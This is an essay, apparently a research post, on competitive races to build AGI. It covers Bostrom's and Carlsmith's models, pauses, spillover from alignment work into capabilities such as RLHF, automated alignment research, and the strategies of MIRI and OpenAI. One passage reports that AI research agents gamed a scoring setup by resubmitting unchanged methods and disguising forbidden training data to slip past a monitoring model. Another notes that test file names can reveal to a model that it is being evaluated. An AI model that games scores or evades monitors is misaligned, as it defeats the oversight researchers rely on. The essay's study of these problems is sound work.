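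Competition makes the developer launch four years earlier, whatever its reason for wanting to beat the rival. The developer may be cooperative, believing that the rival's system is 5 points more dangerous but content to let an equally careful rival win. Or it may be adversarial, considering the two systems equally safe but wanting the profits for itself. In either case, it launches after three years.

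A developer with no rivals might still hurry through part of the work. Bostrom divides the work into the years before anyone has a system capable of AGI and a possible pause between building that system and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest early in the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means hurrying through the first phase and then pausing for some months or a few years.

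Competition makes this plan harder to follow because a developer that is ahead can pause only until someone catches up. Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months. He also lists pausing too early as a possible mistake, since people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help.

Nobody can observe how fast a frontier developer would go without rivals, because every frontier developer has some. That pace is also hard to calculate, since it depends on private judgements about risk and the harm of delay. In the example above, changing only whose future counts raised the best wait from about 9 years to 38, so two honest developers could disagree by decades. A developer hurrying for profit can also claim to be hurrying to save patients, and an outsider can't easily prove it insincere.

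Rivals also affect how fast a developer can go. Bostrom says the time until AGI depends partly on investment driven by today's intense competition. If the competition disappeared, some of the money might too, and the remaining developer might slow down for lack of funds. Its slower pace would then be weak evidence of how careful it wanted to be.

Investment provides some indirect evidence. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard theory predicts delay when an investment is extremely uncertain, because investors who wait can still invest later with better information, but may be unable to undo an investment they have already made. Yet the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a contest in which each side tries to act before the other. The explanation is plausible, but a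 government can acknowledge a danger that it privately considers very unlikely, and such a government might hurry even without a rival.

### Racing against everyone else

Kosoy's deadline comes from other people's progress. People working on alignment may therefore share everything and wish each other well, yet still be racing as a group against everyone else who is building AI. If one of those others launched an unfriendly AI first, the loss would be about as large as possible.

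One defence of Kosoy is that the builders of an unfriendly AI would lose too. If a careless team finishes first and its AI kills everyone, the team gains nothing, unlike the winner of an ordinary race, and would have been better off if Kosoy had beaten it. She is more like someone trying to fireproof a building before a neighbour's faulty wiring sets it alight than someone competing for the team's prize.

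The defence works only if people agree about which AI is unfriendly. A developer is unlikely to think its own system is the dangerous one, so each can say it is trying to build a friendly AI before somebody careless builds an unfriendly one. If two developers both sincerely believed this, they would behave much like enemies.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, gives an example of how this could happen between countries. One country thinks its own superintelligence would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction and its competitor's a 60 percent risk. If the competitor will rush ahead anyway, the country has a strong argument for rushing too, because its own system is less likely to kill everyone and it prefers the world that would follow. But the competitor may believe the same with the numbers reversed. Each then thinks it is protecting the world from the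 other, and at least one of them is wrong about which system is riskier.

So a race can be cooperative toward some participants and adversarial toward others. Kosoy's race is cooperative toward anyone who could solve alignment and adversarial toward anyone who would launch a system without solving it. A team can move from the second group to the first by adopting an alignment method that works, whereas in a race for profit or power it would remain a rival even if it made its system safe.

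### Safe methods that arrive too late

A team can adopt a safe method only if the method exists in time. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes a system's date-competitiveness from its performance and cost. A system is date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner than competing systems, or not much later. A system that would need a prohibitive delay isn't date-competitive, however good it is.

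How much the date matters depends on how AI develops. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single system improves so quickly that whoever has it gains a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and costs half as much. In another scenario, the economy fills with AI over several decades and nobody holds most of the power. Finishing late hardly matters there, because a safe system can still replace others if it is cheap and works well.

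Kokotajlo guessed that training AI to have human values would probably take longer to get right than other approaches, so it would suit the gradual scenario better. Kosoy's mathematical research presumably has the same weakness, since a theory isn't much use to a builder until it is nearly finished. If the theory needs ten years and somebody can build an unsafe superintelligence in six, the theory will come too late even if it is correct.

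A distant deadline also has dangers. If the deadline is many years away, Kokotajlo expects many different designs to appear, and small differences in cost and performance could decide which ones spread. Systems that sacrifice things people value might then gradually replace systems that don't. He therefore suggests hoping for moderate competition over dates, which leaves time for alignment but not enough for this gradual replacement.

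A safe method is more likely to arrive in time if its developers work faster or if somebody delays the unsafe systems. Suppose that each year alignment research has a 10 percent chance of succeeding and unsafe superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving. Alignment then comes first about one time in three, or 10/(10 + 20). Doubling the speed of alignment research raises that chance to one in two. Halving the speed of progress toward unsafe superintelligence has the same effect, and doing both raises the chance to two in three. Someone racing only against the deadline should therefore value the delay as much as the faster research.

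### Moving the deadline

If Kosoy is racing against a deadline, she should welcome a ban or a pause, and she does. She signed the statement calling for one. A developer that wants to win might object even to a pause that applied equally to everyone, because it would prevent or delay the developer's victory. Kosoy's remark that governance only provides more time is not an argument against governance, because her research is short of time.

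In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticises the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless. She writes that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity could either build a safe machine that takes control first or prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. In her experience, people worried about AI had spent many years on the first plan and dismissed the second as unrealistic, although she saw no obvious reason to think the second was harder. She thought slowing some AI research was probably a good idea, but she didn't hold that view strongly.

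Grace answers the objection that people inevitably develop any valuable technology. She lists many that they have pursued slowly or hardly at all because of worries about safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and human genetic modification. Countries have mostly avoided genetic modification of humans without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

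She answers the objection that the whole world would have to cooperate by arguing that people often coordinate without a treaty or a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everyone can see that it would do them no good. Similarly, if unaligned superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, developers who understand this have a reason not to build it. The weakness in the comparison is that people learn about sand by tasting it, while a developer can go on believing that its AI will be safe until it is too late.

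Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but some also show that it can do harm. She reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium on AI could likewise turn gradually into a permanent ban. Anyone who hurries because AI could prevent deaths has reason to worry about this, even if they don't want to beat anybody.

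Carlsmith starts from the fact that making each generation of AI safe takes time. AI systems may do much of the alignment research themselves, but they will need time too. If survival requires slowing down, he writes, anyone who rejects all restraint has in effect decided that "our plan is to die." He particularly favours "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow development later if the evidence of danger grows.

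The usual objection is that a competitor would race anyway. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction might eventually fall to 10 percent if neither country rushed. A country that rushed alone would raise it to 50 percent, and could easily decide that a better position in the world wasn't worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk. The two countries would then be in a stag hunt. Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. That country may rush whatever the other does, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

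A developer can also act alone. It can use its lead over competitors to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead," but only for as long as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, though the remaining developers will still be dangerous. He is more hopeful about national regulation that would require companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to have a neutral third party certify it before they proceed. Agreements between countries are harder because there is no world government to enforce them, and he doubts that creating one would be wise. But frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control.

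Carlsmith also takes the risks of restraint seriously. An international agreement could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and a careless one could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Bostrom adds that work might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A cooperative racer could oppose a particular pause for any of these reasons. Supporting a pause is therefore decent evidence that a developer isn't simply trying to win, especially if it is ahead, but opposing one is much weaker evidence that the developer is simply trying to win.

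A more revealing test would be whether a developer accepts a pause that everyone can verify, that binds all developers equally, and that lets alignment research continue. Such a pause would remove most of the practical objections, so a developer that still refused would have to cite the deaths and dangers that continue during the delay, or admit that it wanted to be first. The research condition may be the hardest to meet. Carlsmith warns that restraint must leave room for the alignment work it is meant to make time for, and some of that work requires powerful AI. A two-year pause that also stopped alignment research would delay the solution by as long as it delayed unsafe AI.

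## Whether alignment work can be sped up without speeding up capabilities

A pause that stops dangerous development but lets alignment research continue will work only if people can tell the two apart. Kosoy's cooperative race has the same requirement, because it is meant to speed up only alignment. If alignment work also makes AI more capable, even a developer that wishes its rivals well brings the deadline closer for all of them. The extent to which alignment work also advances capabilities is called spillover.

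### How alignment work advances capabilities

Alignment and capabilities research share many inputs, including computing power and people who can train large models. Someone who learned to train models for safety research can later take a capabilities job. Safety experiments can slow capabilities work by using chips that would otherwise train a stronger model. But if a company buys more chips so that its safety team can study larger models, it can use them for capabilities work after the study ends. Some alignment research also can't begin until someone has built a frontier model.

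The results of alignment work may also be useful for capabilities, since a method that makes a model do what its developer intends will often make it do what customers want. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post, summarises an older example from Bostrom's 2014 book. Some people hoped that copying a human brain in software would be a safer route to machine intelligence, but those who try may learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI first. That kind of AI borrows from the brain's design without reproducing anyone's values.

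If a safety team publishes a discovery, a rival can use it to build a stronger model, even if the team has no interest in doing so.

In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology are too intertwined for people to suppress only the harmful ones. He wrote that attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade." That is discouraging for a permanent policy of separation, but half a decade might be enough for someone racing a deadline.

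An example with invented numbers shows how much spillover matters. Suppose each unit of alignment work raises safety by 1 and capabilities by s, and one unit of safety is enough to handle one more unit of capability. Each unit of work then increases the margin of safety by 1 − s. If other developers raise capabilities by 5 units a year regardless, keeping the margin from shrinking takes 5/(1 − s) units of alignment work a year.

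| Spillover s | Change in margin per unit of work | Work needed each year to keep the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.8 | 6.25 units |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | 25 units |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | No amount is enough |

If each unit of alignment work also adds 1.2 units of capability, alignment researchers fall further behind by working faster. If it adds 0.8 units, they can keep up by doing 25 units of work, but that adds 20 units of capability to the 5 that others produce. Capabilities then advance five times as fast as they would have without the alignment work, and everyone has less time to notice mistakes.

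Nobody has measured s for any real kind of research, and safety and capabilities may not fit on one scale. The kinds of research can still be roughly ranked.

The mathematical theory of agents probably has the lowest spillover today. It needs few chips and gives a company nothing to sell. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes an early research agenda in which Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argue that people need a theoretical understanding of why they can trust a system, not just a system that seems aligned. Kosoy's research has a similar aim. However, a nearly finished theory of how agents learn and plan might also help people build better agents, so its spillover could rise just as it becomes useful. Dai has a similar worry about what would have happened if MIRI's ideas had almost worked.

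Interpretability research, which tries to find out what a model is computing internally, probably has a moderate spillover into capabilities. A researcher who can see that a model is hiding something may also be able to see why it fails at arithmetic. The spillover varies from one finding to the next and is hard to predict in advance. Training from human feedback probably has some of the largest spillover of any alignment work, and its history is the best known.

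### From safety research to ChatGPT

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it is difficult to write down what people want. People choose the better output from each pair a model produces. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

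OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the new model had 1.3 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training, so a technique that began as safety research became part of the most successful AI product so far.

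In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, Paul Christiano defended his reasons for helping to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a system does and training it to do what they judge good, so researchers needed to find out how well this works. He didn't claim that all RLHF research is beneficial. He wanted people to judge alignment research by whether it addresses real alignment problems, and to stop assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

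A critic replying to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disputed the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. The critic thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

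The $10 billion is a guess, and the comparison with GPT-3 is too simple, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a later series of models, GPT-3.5. But the critic is probably right that behaviour mattered commercially. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because it was posting racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like that, few companies would have built products on it.

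Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that even without the safety researchers, John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or found something equally good. This is a reasonable defence against blame, but it also reduces the credit the safety researchers deserve. If somebody else would have done the same work a year later, they brought forward both its safety benefits and its capability benefits by a year, without changing the ratio between them.

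Commercial use can also influence which alignment problems get attention. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic sell products that have to win customers and avoid liability, and questions whether the resulting methods are suited to preventing catastrophes. A company has an immediate reason to stop its chatbot insulting people, but much less commercial reason to find out whether a future system would deceive its developers in a situation no customer has yet met.

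### Choosing what to speed up

If spillover differs so much between kinds of research, the obvious strategy is to speed up some kinds and delay others. Bostrom named this differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before weapons.

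In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and research funders. They recommend advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and defensive technologies, which protect people from it. They also recommend substitutes that do the same job with less risk, as low-emission energy does. Under this classification, alignment is a safety technology, while an AI design that is easier to control would be a substitute. The strategy requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

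Foreseeing the effects may be the harder part. Nielsen gives the example of a seemingly defensive shield against nuclear missiles, which might make a country more willing to strike first because it felt safe. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it would help against dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether such opinions depend on which danger people are discussing. He suggests that independent evaluators with different backgrounds should regularly reassess each line of work. The time to reassess RLHF would have been before ChatGPT, when people could only guess the size of the market.

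In his paper, Bostrom also wrote that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible," which then gain an advantage over potential enemies. A developer that considers itself the responsible one can make the same exception for spillover. It then has no reason to keep s low, because it welcomes capability gains as long as they are its own. It would also have a reason to want its rivals to fall behind, even though it started with a policy for reducing risk.

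### The publication dilemma

Alignment researchers who discover something useful must decide whether to publish it. Publication lets other developers make their systems safer and lets outsiders look for errors. The lack of such outside checking was half of Dai's complaint about small secretive teams. But publication also gives any capability gains to developers who may ignore the safety part.

Suppose publishing a finding adds 1 to safety and 0.8 to capabilities, so the margin grows by 0.2. If the discoverer keeps it secret, it protects only one developer's systems and adds perhaps 0.3 to safety and 0.1 to capabilities, so the margin also grows by 0.2. The two choices are equally good with these invented numbers. But if careless developers copied only the part that makes models stronger, publication might add just 0.4 to safety, and the margin would shrink by 0.4.

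One compromise is for alignment researchers to withhold ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover anyway. If such an idea is correct, a capabilities researcher will eventually publish it, and alignment researchers can then openly discuss whatever depends on it. Until then, they lose little by working on it privately. But other alignment researchers may need the withheld idea, and if it is wrong, fewer people can notice.

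Spillover also makes secrecy harder to interpret. A developer that withholds a finding with a spillover of 0.8 could be acting out of rivalry or caution, and outsiders can't estimate the spillover of a finding they can't read.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Some developers argue that they have to build frontier models to make them safe, and the case for founding Anthropic includes the same argument. If it is correct, the fastest way to solve alignment requires speeding up capabilities, and nobody can join Kosoy's race toward alignment without also taking part in much of the capabilities race.

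Some safety work probably needs powerful models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that some failures are new at the frontier, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test for them. Methods can also depend on capability. For example, a model that can barely follow an argument is little help in checking another model's reasoning. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant observed that most follow-ups to RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later.

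Rivals decide where the frontier is, so the argument for staying at the frontier has no natural stopping point. Each time a rival releases a stronger model, a safety-minded developer that follows the argument has to build one as strong, and so it will behave much like a developer that is trying to win.

The argument also becomes more persuasive when there are more rivals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can study small models and gain 10 units of safety while adding 2 to capabilities, or build a frontier model and gain 16 while adding 12. Studying small models increases the margin of safety over capabilities by 8, and building the frontier model increases it by 4, so a developer with no rivals should study small models. But if two rivals are about to make most of the same advance, the developer may count only 4 of the 12 units of capabilities as its own. Building then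 appears to increase the margin by 12. If all three developers reason this way, each counts only 4 units as its own, and together they produce an advance that none of them would have chosen without rivals.

However, safety researchers who need a frontier model don't necessarily need to build it themselves. A developer that builds only for safety research should be willing to stop if a competitor gave its researchers full access to an equally strong model. It could also stay some months behind, at least for research that doesn't depend on seeing the newest failures first. Refusing to stop or stay behind under those conditions would be better evidence of rivalry than building a frontier model is.

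Chen and colleagues' experiments give some support to each side. Most used small models that anyone can download, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Further runs used models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. So researchers can do a good deal of work on known failures without studying a frontier model, although a model 4.7 times larger than these small ones is still far from the frontier.

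The researchers in these experiments were AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Someone had to build that model, but using it cost only about $4 an hour. Another experiment used an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8, which outsiders could have studied only with Anthropic's permission. The evidence therefore supports giving safety researchers access to powerful models more strongly than it supports having every safety-minded developer build its own. It can't show whether the most dangerous failures will appear in weaker models first, which is the most important question for the argument.

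### Alignment research by AI agents

If AI agents can do alignment research, the work may go much faster without more human researchers. Frontier models already help develop their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether they can help alignment researchers as much. The agents in the study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

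Researchers score such training by the share of a performance gap that it recovers. If the weak model scores 60 percent on a test, and the strong model could score 80 percent with ideal training but scores 75 percent under the weak model's supervision, the training has recovered three quarters of the gap. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude recovered 97 percent in five days for $18,000, while human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days. The 97 percent is the agents' score on one problem with a clear numerical target, not a success rate, as Jengar calls it.

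The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
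3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests. It disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
6. The agent posted its result where the others could build on it, and started again.

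The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40 to 85 out of 100 would have closed 75 percent of the gap. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

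Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. It usually helped, too, when an auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

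Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 percent on average, but that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

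A further experiment is closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but Sonnet optimised for the same audit that supplied the final score, and production training has to address many more problems than these ten.

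A second monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while some had disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence about agents that would.

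Chen and colleagues first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized," which is fairer because the agents need a test before they can improve a score, and they can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally receive.

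Much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses tasks where success has no clear criterion and human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether many experiments together show that a new system is safe, when they may all share the same mistaken assumption. Training agents on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might spot that but could easily miss a subtler clue.

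Such errors affect the calculation of spillover. Suppose automated work seems to add 1 to safety and adds 0.6 to capabilities, so the margin appears to grow by 0.4. If half of the apparent safety gain is not real, the margin actually shrinks by 0.1, and developers who trust the first figure may go faster because they think it is safe.

### Whether the same agents help capabilities more

The agents' procedure does not require the tests to be about safety. If someone replaced them with tests of programming or mathematics, the agents would use the same procedure to search for ways to make models more capable. Anthropic has published the software so that others can align their own models, and a capabilities team could presumably adapt it.

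Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect agents to help capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, so they train a model, test it, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem. Their experiments took 30 minutes each, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

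Even a large speed-up helps little if much of the work is unaffected. Suppose agents do checkable work ten times as fast and other work no faster. Suppose also that 90 percent of capabilities research is checkable, but only 50 percent of alignment research is. Capabilities research then takes 19 percent of its former time (10 percent for the uncheckable part and 9 percent for the rest), making it about 5.3 times as fast. Alignment research takes 55 percent of its former time, making it about 1.8 times as fast. The percentages are invented, but alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research whenever a smaller share of it is checkable.

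Limits on computing power might narrow the difference. Improvements to a frontier model often need a large, expensive training run to confirm them, and agents can't make the chips run faster. If many alignment experiments remain as small as those in the August study, agents could run hundreds of them while a capabilities team waited for one result. Alignment research would lose this advantage when studying failures that appear only in large models or over long periods.

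The August study doesn't show low spillover either. It rejected methods that made models significantly less capable, and so showed that these failures can be fixed without losing much general ability. But a model that is safer and no weaker is also easier to sell, as RLHF showed. A method can therefore have substantial spillover through the market without raising any capability score.

A developer can still decide how to divide its agents' work between alignment and capabilities. In the example above, suppose it had divided its effort equally and both fields had advanced at the same pace. To keep them advancing at the same pace after the agents arrived, it would have to put about three quarters of its effort into alignment. This would cost a developer with no rivals only some time, but one with a rival close behind could lose its lead. It would have to care more about alignment than about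 who builds the system to accept that risk.

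## How developers with the same aim come to compete

Two developers that want the same outcome can still race each other if each believes its own system is more likely to be aligned than the other's. Most developers probably believe this, since each chose its own methods and knows its own staff.

### A race without greed

Suppose two developers care only about a safe outcome, not money, credit or power. Each thinks that its own system would have a 0.8 chance of being aligned if it took every precaution, and that the other's would have only a 0.5 chance. Each then values the other's win at 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, of its own. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this has the same effect as an enmity of 0.375 (1 − 0.625), even if the developers like each other.

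Suppose also that one developer leads by 0.2. The most safety a leader can maintain in that model is its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2/0.375, or about 0.53. The chance of a good outcome then falls from 0.8 to 0.43 (0.8 × 0.53) by the leader's estimate, and from 0.5 to 0.27 by the follower's. Both would have done better if the follower had promised to stay behind and the leader had believed it.

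The leader's safety depends on how poorly the developers rate each other. In the table, each developer's rating of itself stays at 0.8 and the lead stays at 0.2.

| Chance each gives the other | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of a good outcome, by the leader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

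Distrust rather than greed causes this race, so a promise to share the profits would not stop it, but evidence might. If the follower examined the leader's work and raised its estimate from 0.5 to 0.64, it would no longer have a reason to overtake, even though it would still think its own system better. But the leader may refuse to show its work for fear that the follower will use it carelessly.

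The estimates are probably biased too. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai mentioned the human tendency to think of oneself as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless. If each developer's real chance is 0.65, each only has to overrate itself by 0.15 and underrate the other by 0.15 to arrive at estimates of 0.8 and 0.5.

### MIRI's reason to build it itself

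The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, planned to build a friendly AI itself. In a video online since 2011, quoted by a reader in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained that someone has to build a friendly AI if there is going to be one, and that "'Someone' is us." He also wanted more people to notice the problem and work on it. But the need for someone to build a friendly AI is a reason for MIRI to do it only if nobody else suitable will.

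Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a meeting between MIRI and some of its critics, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it." He had never had much hope of finding another project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

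This distrust depended partly on a technical belief. Yudkowsky thought that a developer has to design an AI for safety from the beginning, and that nobody could add friendliness afterwards to a large system built from assorted parts. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, expected the fastest route to AGI to be such a system, which he called a massive kluge. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed that developers have to start with safety. He thought that the more safety research people have done, the later in development they can add the results.

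If Steinhardt was right, MIRI could publish its research and hope that a faster developer would use it to build AGI. If Yudkowsky was right, no publication could prevent the disaster that a faster developer would cause. So a disagreement about engineering largely determined whether MIRI had rivals. Developers today do much of their alignment training after the main training run, as Steinhardt's view would suggest, but this is weak evidence about systems more capable than people.

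Yudkowsky said the AI didn't necessarily have to be built "in MIRI's basement," but it would have to be built by a project with far more concern for safety than any he could see. He was therefore willing to cooperate with any project that met his standard, but he knew of none.

At the meeting, Steinhardt argued that developers would have a strong incentive to find ways to give AI the right goals well before it exceeded human abilities. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt said he didn't know of anyone. Yudkowsky replied that he expected this still to be true in 30 years. Four years later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training AI on human feedback. Yudkowsky may well think that such work misses the hard part of the problem, but anyone whose standard excludes nearly everyone else's work will also end up with a rival wherever somebody makes progress.

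MIRI's later secrecy made it harder for outsiders to trust MIRI in turn. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled in the comments on Dai's post that MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* understood the reason to be fear of infohazards, or information that is dangerous to spread. That reason is cautious rather than competitive, but the secrecy still left outsiders with little means of checking whether MIRI deserved its confidence in itself.

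MIRI's supporters defend the plan by pointing out that it included a way to stop. Carl Shulman, who worked on the institute's strategy, had argued years earlier that a main purpose of a small team was to be able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Habryka thinks events proved Shulman right, because MIRI tried its approach, concluded that it wouldn't work, and changed course. MIRI deserves credit for that, but the research it gave up was failing. A team that believed it had succeeded, and feared that somebody careless was a month behind, would find it much harder to stop.

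### OpenAI and the cutting edge

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that intended to publish its research and share any patents. Its founders also saw Google as a rival. In an email to Elon Musk that May, which became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about AI projects in general.

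In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with other research and policy institutions. A copy of the charter in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, also includes a commitment to get the wider AI community to adopt safety research. OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

However, the charter also gave OpenAI a reason to compete. OpenAI wrote that to be effective, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. The argument is reasonable, since a laboratory that has fallen behind has less influence over how others build AI and, on this view, less understanding of what they are building. But the argument doesn't specify how close to the front is close enough, and a laboratory that fears losing its influence will want a lead over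 its competitors.

The objector on LessWrong accused OpenAI of drifting from wanting a good outcome to wanting to be the one that brings it about. The charter complicates this account because it already contained both aims in 2018. OpenAI has since shortened its official mission. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. The programmer Willison (2026) compared successive versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 OpenAI deleted nearly everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes are weak evidence of motive, because a company can drop a word from its mission and keep its safety team, or keep the word and disband the team.

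### The promise to stop competing

The charter's most unusual part is the assist clause, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

The two developers in the example lack such a promise. If the follower will help the leader instead of overtaking it, the leader can take every precaution, and by its own estimate the chance of a good outcome rises from 0.43 back to 0.8. But the leader has to believe the promise in advance. It cuts its precautions because it expects someone to overtake it, so a follower's private intention to step aside at the last moment doesn't help.

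A leader can rely little on OpenAI's clause, because it names no outside judge and so leaves OpenAI to decide whether a competitor is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The distrust that causes the race would influence that decision. A follower that gives the leader's system a 0.5 chance and its own 0.8 could sincerely conclude that the leader isn't careful enough to deserve help. The clause would then apply mainly to competitors that OpenAI already trusted and had the least reason to race against.

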